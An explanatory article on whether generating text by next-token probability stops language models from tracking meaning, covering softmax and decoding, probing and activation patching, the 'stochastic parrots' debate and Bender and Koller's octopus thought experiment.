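# Does generating text by probability prevent language models from tracking meaning?

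## How a language model produces text, and what it would be to track meaning

A language model is a computer system that assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use these probabilities to pick one word after another. According to a widely repeated argument, known as "stochastic parrots", chatbots that write this way assemble sentences without regard to what the sentences mean.

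### Scores, probabilities and the choice of a token

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a 12-word German paper title, though in English most tokens roughly match whole words.

To produce one token, the model's neural network takes the text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. (A neural network is a large arrangement of simple arithmetic units, and adjustable numbers called parameters determine what it computes.) A formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, called the next-token distribution. A decoding rule picks one token from this distribution, the program adds that token to the end of the text, and the process repeats with the longer text.

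The softmax formula is

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

where sᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that the operator of the model chooses. The exponential turns a gap between two scores into a ratio between two probabilities. At temperature 1, a token that scores 3 points above another is about 20 times as probable. At temperature 2 the same gap makes it only about 4.5 times as probable, so a higher temperature flattens the distribution and a lower one sharpens it.

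In this example, only three tokens can follow the text "Ann gave Bob her key. The key is now with". The scores below are invented.

| Token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 4 | 0.997 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Ann | 1 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Carl | 0 | under 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

(The column for temperature 1 adds up to 1.01 because of rounding.) Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it gives Bob at every temperature, since temperature never changes the ranking. Sampling draws a token at random according to the distribution. At temperature 1 it gives Bob about 94 times in 100, and at temperature 2 it gives Carl, who has nothing to do with the story, about one time in ten. Jurafsky and Martin explain that greedy decoding produces generic and repetitive text, while plain sampling picks odd tokens often enough to produce weird sentences, because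 the many rare tokens together have a fair share of the probability. A common compromise is to sample at a temperature below 1.

Only that last step involves chance. The network computes the scores from the text before any draw, and under greedy decoding there is no draw. Whether the model tracks who has the key is therefore a question about the scores and whatever inside the network produces them.

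Token-by-token probabilities also give a probability for a whole text, by the chain rule:

P(x₁ … xₙ) = ∏ₜ P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

The probability of a sequence is the probability of its first token, times that of the second token given the first, and so on to the end. If the model gives "Bob" a probability of 0.94 and then gives a full stop 0.5, the continuation "Bob." has a probability of 0.47. This rule holds for any probability distribution over sequences, including one that describes what a careful human writer is likely to write. It does not specify how a system arrives at each probability.

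Very different systems fit this description. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, describes the older N-gram models, which estimated each factor by counting word sequences in a body of text, typically with a context of about three words. Given only "is now with", such a model produces the same distribution whether Ann gave Bob the key or Bob gave it to Ann. Counting soon becomes unworkable for longer contexts, because a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10⁵⁰ ten-word sequences, nearly all of which appear in no text. A neural network instead learns a function from the context to the scores, and it can apply that function to sequences that never occurred in its training text. Both kinds of system generate text by probability, but only the neural network has the first sentence of the key story in its context when it scores Bob and Ann.

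### Where the scores come from

Training sets a language model's parameters by reducing a measure of error called cross-entropy loss. At each position, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With the invented scores at temperature 1 (and natural logarithms), the loss is 0.07 if the next token is Bob and 4.07 if it is Carl. After each error, training adjusts the parameters to raise the score of the token that occurred and lower the others. The formula has no term for truth or meaning, but it defines only what counts as success, and a network could reach a low loss in more than one way.

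Pretraining applies this measure to an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. At each position, the model receives the true text up to that point and computes a distribution. The training program then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter contributed to the loss, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the scale with models such as Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. They also list sentences whose last words a model might learn to predict. Completing "The square root of 4 is" requires arithmetic, and completing "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by" requires knowing that all three are flowers. "The professor said that" may teach a model to expect "he", which reflects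 a bias in the text rather than the meaning of "professor". Learning any of these lowers the loss in the same way, so a low loss does not show how much of the improvement came from what sentences say and how much from habits of wording.

Chatbots have also gone through post-training because, as Jurafsky and Martin put it in an earlier draft of their book, there are limits to what one can expect from a model trained only to predict web text. Instruction tuning continues training with the same loss on a collection of instructions and good responses. In preference alignment, people or another model compare two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred one more likely. A further stage uses problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics or logic, and reinforces correct responses. The model still computes scores, converts them and picks a token, but its distribution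 no longer estimates how a web page would continue. Schüle argues that alignment mainly steers the output and leaves a model's semantic abilities largely as they were, since earlier GPT models had similar abilities without it. He notes that Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière take the contrary view. His argument concerns techniques such as training on human feedback, so it leaves open what effect training on checked answers has.

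### Four things that go by the name of meaning

The sentences "Ann gave Bob the key" and "Bob gave Ann the key" contain the same words but have different truth conditions, meaning that the world would have to be different for each to be true. The usual explanation is compositionality, the principle that a sentence's meaning depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. The German logician Gottlob Frege held this view about what he called sense. He thought that the senses of the words make up the sense of the sentence, which is a thought that can be true or false.

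Reference is the relation between a word and the thing it stands for. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to the planet Venus, yet someone can learn something from hearing that they are the same body. Frege used such cases to argue that sense and reference are distinct. A sentence can also have truth conditions when its subject refers to nobody, as in Bertrand Russell's example "The present King of France is bald." France has no king, but Russell could still say that the sentence would be true if France had exactly one king and he were bald. The connection between words and things outside language is also called grounding, and the lack of it is a standard objection to models that learn from text alone.

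"Meaning" can also refer to a speaker's communicative intent, what she wants to get across by saying something. "The key is with Bob" can be a hint about where to go or an accusation of theft, but its truth conditions are the same in both cases. Sometimes people who say "it doesn't know what the words mean" are talking about conscious understanding, whether the model has any experience of grasping the sentence. Schüle points out that Frege's and Russell's theories do not directly involve intentions, beliefs or consciousness, and that an analysis that did might reach a different conclusion.

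He argues that if meaning is reference alone, the internal representations of a text-only model are meaningless unless something connects them to the world indirectly, but that if meaning includes sense, they may well have some meaning. A word's representation in such a model changes with its context, stays the same in the same context, and helps determine the representation of the sentence. Frege wrote similar things about sense. But this analogy is based on the general design of the models, so it provides no test of whether a given model distinguishes the two key sentences in the right way.

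A model tracks the meaning of a sentence if it has internal states or output probabilities that vary with the sentence's truth conditions, not only with its wording, and that shape what the model writes. For example, changing "Ann gave Bob the key" to "Bob gave Ann the key" should correctly change the model's predictions about the key. Changing it to "Bob received the key from Ann" should affect those predictions little or not at all. Tracking can be a matter of degree, since a model might keep good track of who has what but fail when a sentence contains a negation.

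The definition of tracking meaning requires only that a model's states change as the truth conditions change, which anyone can test with sentences about an invented Ann and an invented Bob. A philosopher could object that a sentence about Bob has no truth conditions until "Bob" refers to someone, so nothing that lacks reference can track them, but the definition doesn't require reference. Because the requirement is so limited, a positive result doesn't show whether the model means anything by its words or has any experience of them.

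### Behaviour, probes and interventions

Researchers have three ways of looking for such states. The most direct is to test behaviour, by giving the model sentences that differ in meaning and comparing its answers or probabilities. If the probability of "Bob" is high after Ann gives him the key and drops once he gives it back, the output varies with the situation, which is part of what the definition requires. But a simple rule may give the same answers. Mueller (2026) illustrates this in a set of university lecture slides, *Evaluation and Interpretability, Pt. II*, with a program that labels remarks positive or negative using only a short list of keywords such as "great" and "hate". It correctly labels "The movie was great" positive and "I hated it" negative, but it would mislabel "The movie was not great". In the key story, the rule "name whoever comes right after 'gave'" would pass many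 simple tests. Harder tests can rule out that rule and others like it, but they can never rule out every rule that nobody has thought of.

A probe looks inside. It is a small classifier that takes the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes at some layer while it processes a text, and predicts a property from them. In the simplest version

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where h is the list of activations, W and b are numbers that the probe learns from labelled examples, and g converts the result into a prediction. A researcher might run a model on thousands of stories about keys, label each with the person who ends up holding the key, and train a probe on the activations at the last token. If the probe then names the right person for new stories, the activations contain that information, or at least something that goes along with it. In stories that all use "gave", the name after the verb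 goes along with it perfectly.

A probe can also mislead if it is large enough to learn the task by itself, because its success may then reflect its own capacity and not what the model encodes. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) traces this concern to work by John Hewitt and Percy Liang. They proposed a control task, in which the same kind of probe is trained on random labels and its accuracy is subtracted from the accuracy on the real labels. If a probe scores 95% on the key-holders and 90% on random labels, its success is very little evidence that the model encodes who holds the key. Failure is also hard to interpret, since the model may encode the information in a form that a simple probe cannot extract.

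The more serious limit is that the model may never use what the probe finds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the internal workings of neural networks, warns that activations can hold leftovers of earlier processing that no later step uses. *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists the finding that probes have recovered the correct answer from activations even when the model's output was a fabrication. *Representation in large language models* (2025), however, argues that if a carefully selected probe succeeds, the network's later layers could use the information too. That may be right, but it doesn't show that they do use it, and tracking meaning as defined above requires that the states shape the output.

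Interventions address this gap. The researcher changes the activations while the model is running and checks whether the output changes as predicted. One version removes information. If the probe reads the property along a direction w, the researcher replaces h with

h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

which deletes whatever h has in that direction. If the model then gets worse at saying who has the key, it was probably relying on that information. If nothing happens, Barez and colleagues caution, the model may still have been using it, because a second copy elsewhere in the network can keep the behaviour going. Removal can also damage neighbouring information, in which case a drop in performance proves less than it seems to.

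Another version, activation patching, copies activations from one run of the model into another. The researcher runs the model on a story in which Ann gives Carl the key, saves the relevant part of the activations, and inserts it into a run on the story about Bob. If the model now gives Carl the higher probability, the inserted activations carry information about the new holder and the model uses it. This is stronger evidence than a drop in performance, because almost any damage makes a network worse, but few changes would make it favor Carl in particular. The result shows that the activations influence the output, but it does not explain the whole mechanism. The change may affect several features at once or work through a route that the model does not normally take, and a direction that works on one set of texts may fail on another.

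A successful patch also does not by itself separate meaning from wording, because the saved state might record only which name followed "gave". The researcher can test this by taking the state from a story that reaches the same situation in other words, such as one where Carl buys the key from Ann. If patching in that state also makes the model continue as if Carl has the key, the name after "gave" cannot explain the result, because that story does not contain the word.

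## The claim that probabilistic text is put together without reference to meaning

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by the computational linguist Emily Bender with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. "Stochastic" means involving chance, and parrots repeat words without understanding them. The paper mainly warns about the costs and social harms of ever larger language models, but it also describes how they write. According to Bender and her colleagues, a language model haphazardly stitches together linguistic forms from its training data, using information about how likely they are to combine but "without any reference to meaning". Linguistic forms are the observable marks or sounds of language, apart from what they are about.

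"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that a language model produces text without communicative intent, a model of the world, or a model of the reader's state of mind, because its training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener.

Experiments can most directly test the claim that language models lack a model of the world. If "a model of the world" means an internal record of the situation a text describes, a researcher can look for a record of who has the key in a story, change it, and check whether the language model continues the story accordingly. Researchers have found records of this kind in models trained on board games. A similar experiment could test the claim that language models lack a model of the reader. A researcher could ask a language model for directions to Bob's house, once for his neighbour and once for a stranger to the town, and look for an internal state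 that varies with what the reader knows and affects how much the language model explains.

Communicative intent is harder to test. Experiments can show whether, before a model writes a sentence, something inside it has already determined what the sentence will convey. But if intent also requires wanting to change somebody's mind, or being answerable for what one says, people could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the model has intent.

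### What the phrase means to its authors and critics in 2026

In a May blog post, *Stochastic Parrots*, Bender (2026) describes following the phrase on social media in the five years since the paper appeared, at first out of a linguist's interest in how a new coinage develops. Her own case against the models rests on their learning only from the form of language. That reason doesn't depend on probability, and would apply equally to a system that learned from the same text but involved no chance.

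The phrase "without any reference to meaning" describes how a system produces text, so evidence about that process helps show whether the phrase is true of language models. The evidence would be irrelevant only if meaning were defined to require something that no amount of text could supply, such as a speaker's intent. The phrase would then be true of language models whatever happened inside them, but we could no longer infer from it whether a model can keep track of facts such as who has the key.

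In a March 2026 blog post, *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot*, Mitchell applies the phrase "stochastic parrot" to language models but not to the wider AI systems that companies build around them. She also explains that the phrase was meant to name a mistake in reasoning, in which people conclude that language models are intelligent because they produce fluent language, which people associate with intelligence. That is a mistake, but exposing it does not show that language models fail to track meaning, because a model could be fluent and also track meaning.

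In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026) similarly distinguishes a model's training objective from the deployed system. One of Lin's examples is GeneGPT, which connects a language model to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. This shows that "next-token predictor" is a poor guide to what a whole product can do. The result is weaker evidence about whether the model tracks meaning, because the language model still has to turn the question into a database query and might do that by matching keywords.

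People use the phrase to make different claims. Manheim (2026), in *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, distinguishes seven of them and judges each one.

| Manheim's name for the claim | What it asserts about language models | His verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Markovian | They only chain tokens together by transition statistics | Dead |
| Optimization-artifact | Their apparent competence is brittle pattern-matching | Ill or dead |
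| Unreasoning | Their internal processes are the wrong kind for reasoning | Ill or dead |
| Frozen | They cannot really update their beliefs | Dead |
| Teleological | They have no goals of their own | Ill |
| Social normative | They cannot be accountable for what they say | Caged and unkillable |
| Spiritual | They lack some non-computational ingredient | Unkillable |

He finds the unreasoning, optimization-artifact and social normative claims in the 2021 paper. He complains that the slogan lets a critic who loses the argument over one claim move to another without anyone noticing. His list has no separate entry for grounding, although he mentions the problem in a note. This is a gap because a missing connection to the world is close to the centre of Bender's case. The post is also short, and its verdicts are more confident than its evidence supports. But separating the claims is useful here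 because only some of them concern tracking meaning. A system could keep perfect track of who has the key and still have no goals and nobody to hold it to account.

### The popular argument

In everyday use, the phrase usually comes with an argument that starts from probability. *ChatGPT Can't Write*, a blog post on writing, argues that ChatGPT neither draws on cultures nor enters into dialogue with them, because it "merely computes the next probable token". An article in the magazine Communications of the ACM argues that because each next word is chosen for its plausibility, the output is unlikely to contain new ideas. The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks*, about a public debate between Bender and the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck, asks whether chatbots really understand or are "just a mass of data and calculations" that simulates understanding. That question assumes that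 calculation excludes understanding, which would need to be shown.

Applied to meaning, the argument is:

- **Premise:** A language model writes by repeatedly drawing a token from a learned probability distribution.
- **Conclusion:** Therefore, it puts its sentences together without regard to what they mean.

The premise does not mention meaning, so the argument needs a further premise that whatever writes in this way disregards meaning. People who give the argument rarely state this further premise, and "in this way" could refer to the use of chance in picking a token, to writing one token at a time, or to the training that produced the probabilities. One counterexample is enough to refute each version.

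### Chance in the choice of a token

*In defense of stochastic parrots*, a newsletter essay, explains "stochastic" with a poker hand. Nobody can predict a single deal, but many deals follow a definite distribution. A language model's output follows the same pattern when its tokens are sampled. Nobody on either side of the debate believes that a model starts tracking meaning when it switches to greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so randomness is not what would prevent it from doing so. An N-gram model that uses only "is now with" as context has no more information about the key when it always picks its top-scoring name.

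Mitchell points out that training also involves chance, because the training method, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts the parameters using randomly chosen batches of text. An engineer could remove that chance too, by fixing the order of the texts and the starting values of the parameters. Training would then produce the same network every time, but this would not help settle whether the network tracks meaning.

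Greedy decoding shows that the critics' real objection is not to chance, which is in any case compatible with meaning. Suppose a program holds this morning's weather records for three Norwegian towns, with rain in Bergen and dry weather in Oslo and Bodø. It picks one record at random and prints it as a sentence, so it can print "It is raining in Bergen", "It is dry in Oslo" or "It is dry in Bodø", each with a probability of 1/3. Nobody can predict which sentence will appear, but all three are true. "It is raining in Oslo" has a probability of zero, and if the rain reaches Oslo and the records change, the probabilities change too.

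A critic could reply that a programmer connected the words to the weather records, while nobody did this for a language model. The objection is fair, but it concerns where a connection to the world could come from, and it would apply equally if neither system involved chance.

### Writing one token at a time

The same weather reports can come from a table of next-word probabilities. This matters because the obstacle to tracking meaning may be that a language model produces one token after another, whereas the weather program decides on a fact first and then words it. After "It is", the table gives "raining" a probability of 1/3 and "dry" a probability of 2/3. After "It is raining in", it gives Bergen a probability of 1, and after "It is dry in", it gives Oslo and Bodø 1/2 each. "It is dry in Oslo" then has a probability of 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, as before. A device that samples from this table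 writes the same true reports as the program, with the same frequencies.

This works for any distribution over texts of limited length. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, give the general formula. If P(x) is the probability of a complete text x, then the probability that token y comes next after the text s is

P(y | s) = Σₜ P(s·y·t) / Σᵤ P(s·u)

where s·y·t is the text made by joining s, y and t, the upper sum covers every way t of completing the text after y, and the lower sum covers every way u of completing it after s. In the weather example, "dry" has a probability of 2/3 because two of the three complete reports beginning "It is" continue with "dry". So a correct next-token probability can depend on whole sentences that nobody has written yet. It's easy to read "predicts the next word" as "looks only one word ahead", but the format does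 not require that.

*Structured Voronoi Sampling (2023)* notes that every language model has next-token probabilities, but not every set of next-token probabilities defines a distribution over finished texts. For example, if the probability of ending the text is always zero, generation continues forever.

Manheim takes a different approach, denying that language models are Markov chains on the grounds that they learn rich internal representations. In the strict sense, though, most of them are Markov chains. A process is N-Markov if the next symbol depends only on the last N symbols, and *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal (2024)* describes standard decoding with a context window of N tokens in these terms. No table could list a distribution for every possible window, so the network has to compute each one, and the term "Markov chain" doesn't specify how. The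 label is accurate for a model with a fixed window, but it gives no reason to think that the model disregards meaning.

The format does have a drawback, since choosing the most probable token at each step can miss the most probable sentence. Suppose that the rain report has a probability of 0.4 and the two dry reports 0.3 each. Greedy decoding picks "dry" after "It is", because the dry reports have a combined probability of 0.6, and ends with a report that has a probability of only 0.3. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models (2026)* explains that finding the most probable complete sentence can be hard even where every next-token probability is easy to compute. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models (2025)* gives the example of finding the probability that a text of a given length ends in the word "love". One would have to add up the probabilities of all the texts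 that end that way, and their number grows exponentially with the length.

*Diffusion Language Models (2026)* describes another disadvantage, which is that a model that writes from left to right commits to each token and cannot easily go back. Diffusion models do not have to write in that order. If writing from left to right kept meaning out, switching to a diffusion model would help restore it, but this is as implausible as the same claim about greedy decoding.

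### Next-token probabilities that are too hard to compute

A next-token probability can be well defined and still take too long to compute. Cao and Vempala give the example of the prompt "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A program can produce any number of correct documents of this kind by picking the primes first, multiplying them, and printing the product before the factors. A model that writes from left to right starts with the product and has to factor it, which mathematicians generally assume is infeasible for large enough numbers.

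Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, prove a general version of this using logical formulas such as "(A or not B or C) and (A or not D)". An assignment sets each letter to true (1) or false (0), and it satisfies the formula if it makes the formula true. Each document in their example is a formula followed by one satisfying assignment, with all of that formula's satisfying assignments equally likely. Checking such a document is easy, but predicting the first digit after the formula can be extremely hard because it depends on which assignments satisfy the formula.

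Their proof turns any formula F into a related formula G, so that the first digit after G reveals whether F has a solution. One way to build G is to add a new letter, N, and put it first:

G = (N is false and every other letter is false) or (N is true and F holds)

G always has a solution in which everything is false. Each solution of F gives G one more solution, which begins with 1. If F has m solutions, the probability that the first digit is 1 is therefore m / (m + 1), which is 0 when F has no solution and at least 1/2 otherwise. A model that could tell these cases apart for every formula would solve the satisfiability problem, a standard example of a problem whose solutions are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find.

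Lin and colleagues' result holds however much data and computing go into training a model. They assume that no efficient procedure can solve every instance of the satisfiability problem, even with a store of precomputed help that grows moderately (polynomially) with the length of the problem (NP ⊄ P/poly). A model's trained parameters are a store of this kind. They also prove that approximating such probabilities is hard, even where none of them is zero. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models (2024)* reaches a similar result from a weaker assumption (P ≠ NP): for some easily checked conditions on a whole text, no efficient next-token model can write exactly the texts that meet the condition and that an original model could write.

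Hidden intermediate text partly overcomes this limit. Lin and colleagues show that a model that first writes tokens the reader never sees can produce distributions over visible text that an ordinary model cannot. *Beyond Autoregression (2024)* also notes that intermediate reasoning steps extend what these models can express. In the example with primes, a model could write the primes in a hidden draft, multiply them, and then print the document. But the draft doesn't help when someone else supplies the number, because the model still has to factor it.

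Lin and colleagues conclude that ordinary next-token models do not have the right structure to capture some important regularities of language, including whether a text is logically coherent. This is the strongest support the next-token format gives the popular argument, because logical coherence is a matter of meaning. But the theorem concerns performance across all inputs as they grow longer, and it limits people as well. A logician who reads a formula with 10,000 letters knows what would make it true, and can check a proposed solution, even if she can't find one. Her failure to find one doesn't show that she is ignoring the formula's meaning. Following a key through a story is also much easier, since it only requires updating one name each time the key changes hands. The theorem shows that no efficient model can track every consequence of every text, but a model could still track many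 of them.

### Training to predict text

A language model could learn about meaning even though training rewards it only for predicting text, because a loss can reward something that does not appear in its formula. This answers a defender of the popular argument who might say that a model trained only to predict text would not learn anything about meaning.

Suppose that in a large set of stories about the key, half begin "Ann gave Bob the key" and half begin "Bob gave Ann the key". Each continues "The key is now with", followed by one of the two names. In 95% of the stories, the writer names the person who received the key, and in the other 5% the writer names the giver by mistake. The loss on each name is still −log p, but with base-2 logarithms, so it is measured in bits.

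Consider a predictor that does not use the first sentence. Across the whole set, Bob and Ann are equally common as the final name, so the best it can do is to give each a probability of 0.5. Its loss is −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit per story. A predictor that tracks who received the key can give that person a probability of 0.95, so its average loss is

−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits

Tracking who has the key lowers the loss on these stories by about 0.71 bits each time, so training reinforces it even though some of the stories are wrong.

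The calculation shows only that tracking would be rewarded, and other ways of predicting could be rewarded equally. The template "name whoever comes right after 'gave'" also reaches 0.29 bits on these stories. It would do worse if the wording varied more. If a tenth of the stories began "Bob received the key from Ann" or the reverse, and the template could only guess in those, its average loss would rise to 0.9 × 0.29 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.36 bits. Adding a second template for "received" would bring the loss back to 0.29 bits. But real text describes handing over a key in so many ways that the list of templates would become very long, and keeping a record of who holds the key might take less of the network's capacity. Whether a given network learns to do this depends on the network and its training.

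Cao and Vempala prove more generally that if a small program can distinguish a model's continuations from real ones, there is a somewhat larger model with a lower loss. The program, which they call a distinguisher, reads k tokens of a text together with everything before them and outputs 1 or 0. It could, for example, output 1 whenever the key turns up with the wrong person. Its advantage, α, is how much more often it outputs 1 on the model's continuations than on the real ones, averaged over positions in the text. The larger model gives less probability to the continuations that the program flags, multiplying each by e^(−α) and rescaling the rest. This lowers the loss per token by at least α²/4k. For an advantage of 0.1 over stretches of 20 tokens, that is a small reduction of 0.000125 (in natural logarithms).

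So if a model already has the lowest loss possible for its size, and a slightly larger one would hardly improve on it, then no small program can have much of an advantage in telling the model's text from the training text. This holds even if nobody knows what the programs check for. If a small program can detect a certain kind of nonsense within k tokens, a model trained in this way will produce that nonsense at most slightly more often than it appears in the training text.

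This result is striking for a measure that scores one token at a time, but it has limits. Cao and Vempala prove it for recurrent neural networks, an older design than the one behind most current chatbots. They also assume that training finds the lowest loss, and they allow the network's running time to grow exponentially with k. The guarantee holds on average over texts like those in the training data, so a model could satisfy it and still fail on an unusual story. It also covers only the text a model produces, not the internal states that produce it, so a large enough collection of templates might pass the same checks.

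Pretraining is also only part of training. Zhicheng Lin stresses that instruction tuning and training on human preferences change the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so an argument from web-text prediction leaves out part of how a chatbot got its probabilities. The argument relies on the general principle that a process cannot produce sensitivity to meaning unless its measure of success includes meaning. Manheim notes that human cognition is a product of evolution, which selects for survival and reproduction, so the principle seems to rule out human sensitivity to meaning too.

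### A valid argument would need a different premise

Bender's premise about form could replace the one about probability. If a system that learns only from form cannot acquire meaning, and language models learn only from form, the conclusion does follow. Popular accounts often mix the two premises. Elizabeth Weil, in a magazine profile of Bender, combines the point that the models are built on statistics with the point that they have no access to the things words refer to. Only the lack of access supports the conclusion. Bender and Alexander Koller defended the premise about form in 2020 with a thought experiment about an octopus.

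The popular argument is invalid if it relies on probability alone. A network could learn to keep a record of who has the key in a story, compute its next-token distribution from that record, and then draw a name at random. Its text would be probabilistic but would still be put together with reference to meaning. The argument's conclusion is true of some models, however, such as an N-gram model that uses only three words of context. A chatbot may resemble one of these systems on simple stories and the other on harder ones, and finding out requires evidence about the chatbot itself.

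## The octopus thought experiment: form, reference and intention

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn meaning. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.)

Their argument is about training data, not about how a model picks its words. They define a language model as any system trained only to predict strings of text, whether or not it works through them in order. One of their main examples is BERT, which fills in missing words instead of writing from left to right.

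### Meaning as a relation between expressions and intents

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation

M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents, the things people want to get across. A pair (e, i) belongs to M if someone can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. Understanding is the process of getting from e to i. Intents are about something outside language, which can be a real window that someone wants open, or something abstract like a bank account.

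They also describe a second relation, C ⊆ E × S, which pairs each expression with its conventional meaning, the part that stays the same whenever people use it. In her February lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, Bender (2026) illustrates the difference with someone who wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining. The answer "Yes" conventionally means that it is raining. If the person who asked takes this as advice to bring the umbrella, the person who answered can fairly reply that she didn't say that.

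Bender and Koller don't choose between theories of conventional meaning. They require only that it have an interpretation, such as a way of testing a sentence for truth against a model of the world. They then claim that text alone gives a learner too little information to work out how expressions relate to either speakers' intents (M) or conventional meanings (C). The claim about C matters most for tracking meaning because it concerns truth conditions rather than what a speaker wants.

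### The octopus, the catapult and the bear

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. He knows no English and cannot see either island, but he is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time he learns to predict B's replies accurately. Then he cuts the cable and starts answering A himself.

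O does well with small talk, because his replies only have to fit the conversation. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building it, and asks what B thinks. O doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so he could not build the catapult. He answers "Cool idea, great job!" because B often wrote that when A talked about ropes and nails. A may accept this reply, but Bender and Koller argue that its meaning comes entirely from her, because she assumes that the sender meant something. Later, a bear chases A, who grabs a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller think O would fail here, because a useful answer requires connecting words to real things and reasoning about those things.

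The story combines the ability to identify objects with the ability to give advice. Nearly everyone agrees that O would fail to pick a coconut out of a pile of fruit. He would need a link between the word and something he can perceive, and he has never had one. It is less obvious that he would have to fail at advising A about the sticks, because he only needs to send the right words, and the messages he has read may contain a lot of information about how sticks, weapons and frightened animals behave.

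Bender and Koller argue that no amount of text would let O keep up the deception, because people constantly have new things to communicate and he would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But a program without grounding could instead record who has a key in a story and update the record whenever the key changes hands. It could then follow any number of new stories without having memorised them. O might or might not be able to learn such a program from text, but the argument about memorisation doesn't rule it out.

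### Learning Java from code alone

Bender and Koller give a simpler example using the programming language Java. They take the meaning of a program to be the function from its inputs to its outputs. Suppose engineers train a model on all the well-formed Java code published on GitHub, but give it no compiler or sample inputs and outputs, and then ask it to run a program. Bender and Koller argue that the model can't, because the text of the programs doesn't include information on how to run them.

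In a companion example, a model learns from English text and a large collection of photographs, but nothing connects the two. The examiner shows it a picture and asks how many dogs are jumping. Bender and Koller admit that both tests are ridiculous, and say this is their point, because the training data lacks what the task requires.

Colleagues objected that the code on GitHub contains unit tests, short pieces of code that check whether a program gives the right output. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could conceivably work out the meaning of Java from these. But they say the learner's developers would have to equip it to identify and interpret the tests, and it would then have partial grounding as well as form.

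In *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the paper and the debate that followed, Julian Michael replies that a model needs no special equipment for this. If the function f squares its input, the text "assertEquals(f(3)," will nearly always continue with 9. Because such lines occur in its training text, the model has to find the value of f(3) to predict the next token. Other code gives less direct clues. For example, programs nearly always look up items in a list using numbers within the list's length, which restricts what the arithmetic that produced those numbers could be. But Michael acknowledges that programmers choose which outputs to test, and that if their choices follow a pattern, a learner may be unable to separate that pattern from the rules of Java.

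This reply seriously weakens the Java example, because it shows that plain text can contain inputs paired with outputs. Bender and Koller can keep their conclusion by calling unit tests a kind of grounding. But web text also contains many questions followed by answers, and sums followed by results. If these count as grounding too, hardly any real language model learns only from form.

### What GPT-2 did, and how the prediction fared

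Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a text-only model from 2019. Their prompt was the start of a story in which a man named Robinson, holding some sticks and chased by a bear, asks a survivalist for help. They printed the first five continuations it produced. In one, the survivalist tells Robinson to punch the bear with a stick and then run to the store. In another, he tells Robinson to place the sticks over his head so that his heart will stop and he will feel no fear. None of the advice would have helped, which Bender and Koller attribute to GPT-2 not knowing what the text meant.

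They also had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals". Its answers were seven, six, ten and five, and one completion gave no number. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

The prediction about arithmetic soon failed. Michael reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen tried several of the paper's prompts on GPT-3, a larger model also trained to predict text, and it got the arithmetic right. It also gave reasonable advice about the bear after the prompt was carefully reworded. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* mentions the arithmetic claim as a favourite example of how sceptics changed their position as the models improved.

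Michael points out that the paper's main claim doesn't depend on these trials. Bender and Koller say that a system trained only on form would fail some sufficiently sensitive test, so passing one test can't refute them. GPT-3 may also have been repeating published advice about bears, which would be little evidence of how it would handle a new danger. But GPT-2's failures also call for caution, because it was trained to continue web text, in which a character in a story can easily get a sum wrong. Its wrong answers therefore don't show that it lacked the information needed for the right ones. Anyone who counts GPT-2's errors as evidence that text-only models don't learn meaning should count GPT-3's correct answers as at least some evidence that they do.

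### Traces of the world in text

A learner can sometimes work out the structure of something it never observes. Michael applies this to the octopus with an example about colour. Suppose O has learned from the messages where every colour word falls on three scales: light to dark, warm to cool, and saturated to washed out. He doesn't know what any of these words refer to. He then swims to the surface, where A shows him what "light", "warm" and "saturated" look like, along with their opposites. He can work out what "lavender" looks like from those six demonstrations, without ever seeing anything lavender. Michael concludes that O learned the meaning of "lavender" partly underwater and partly on land.

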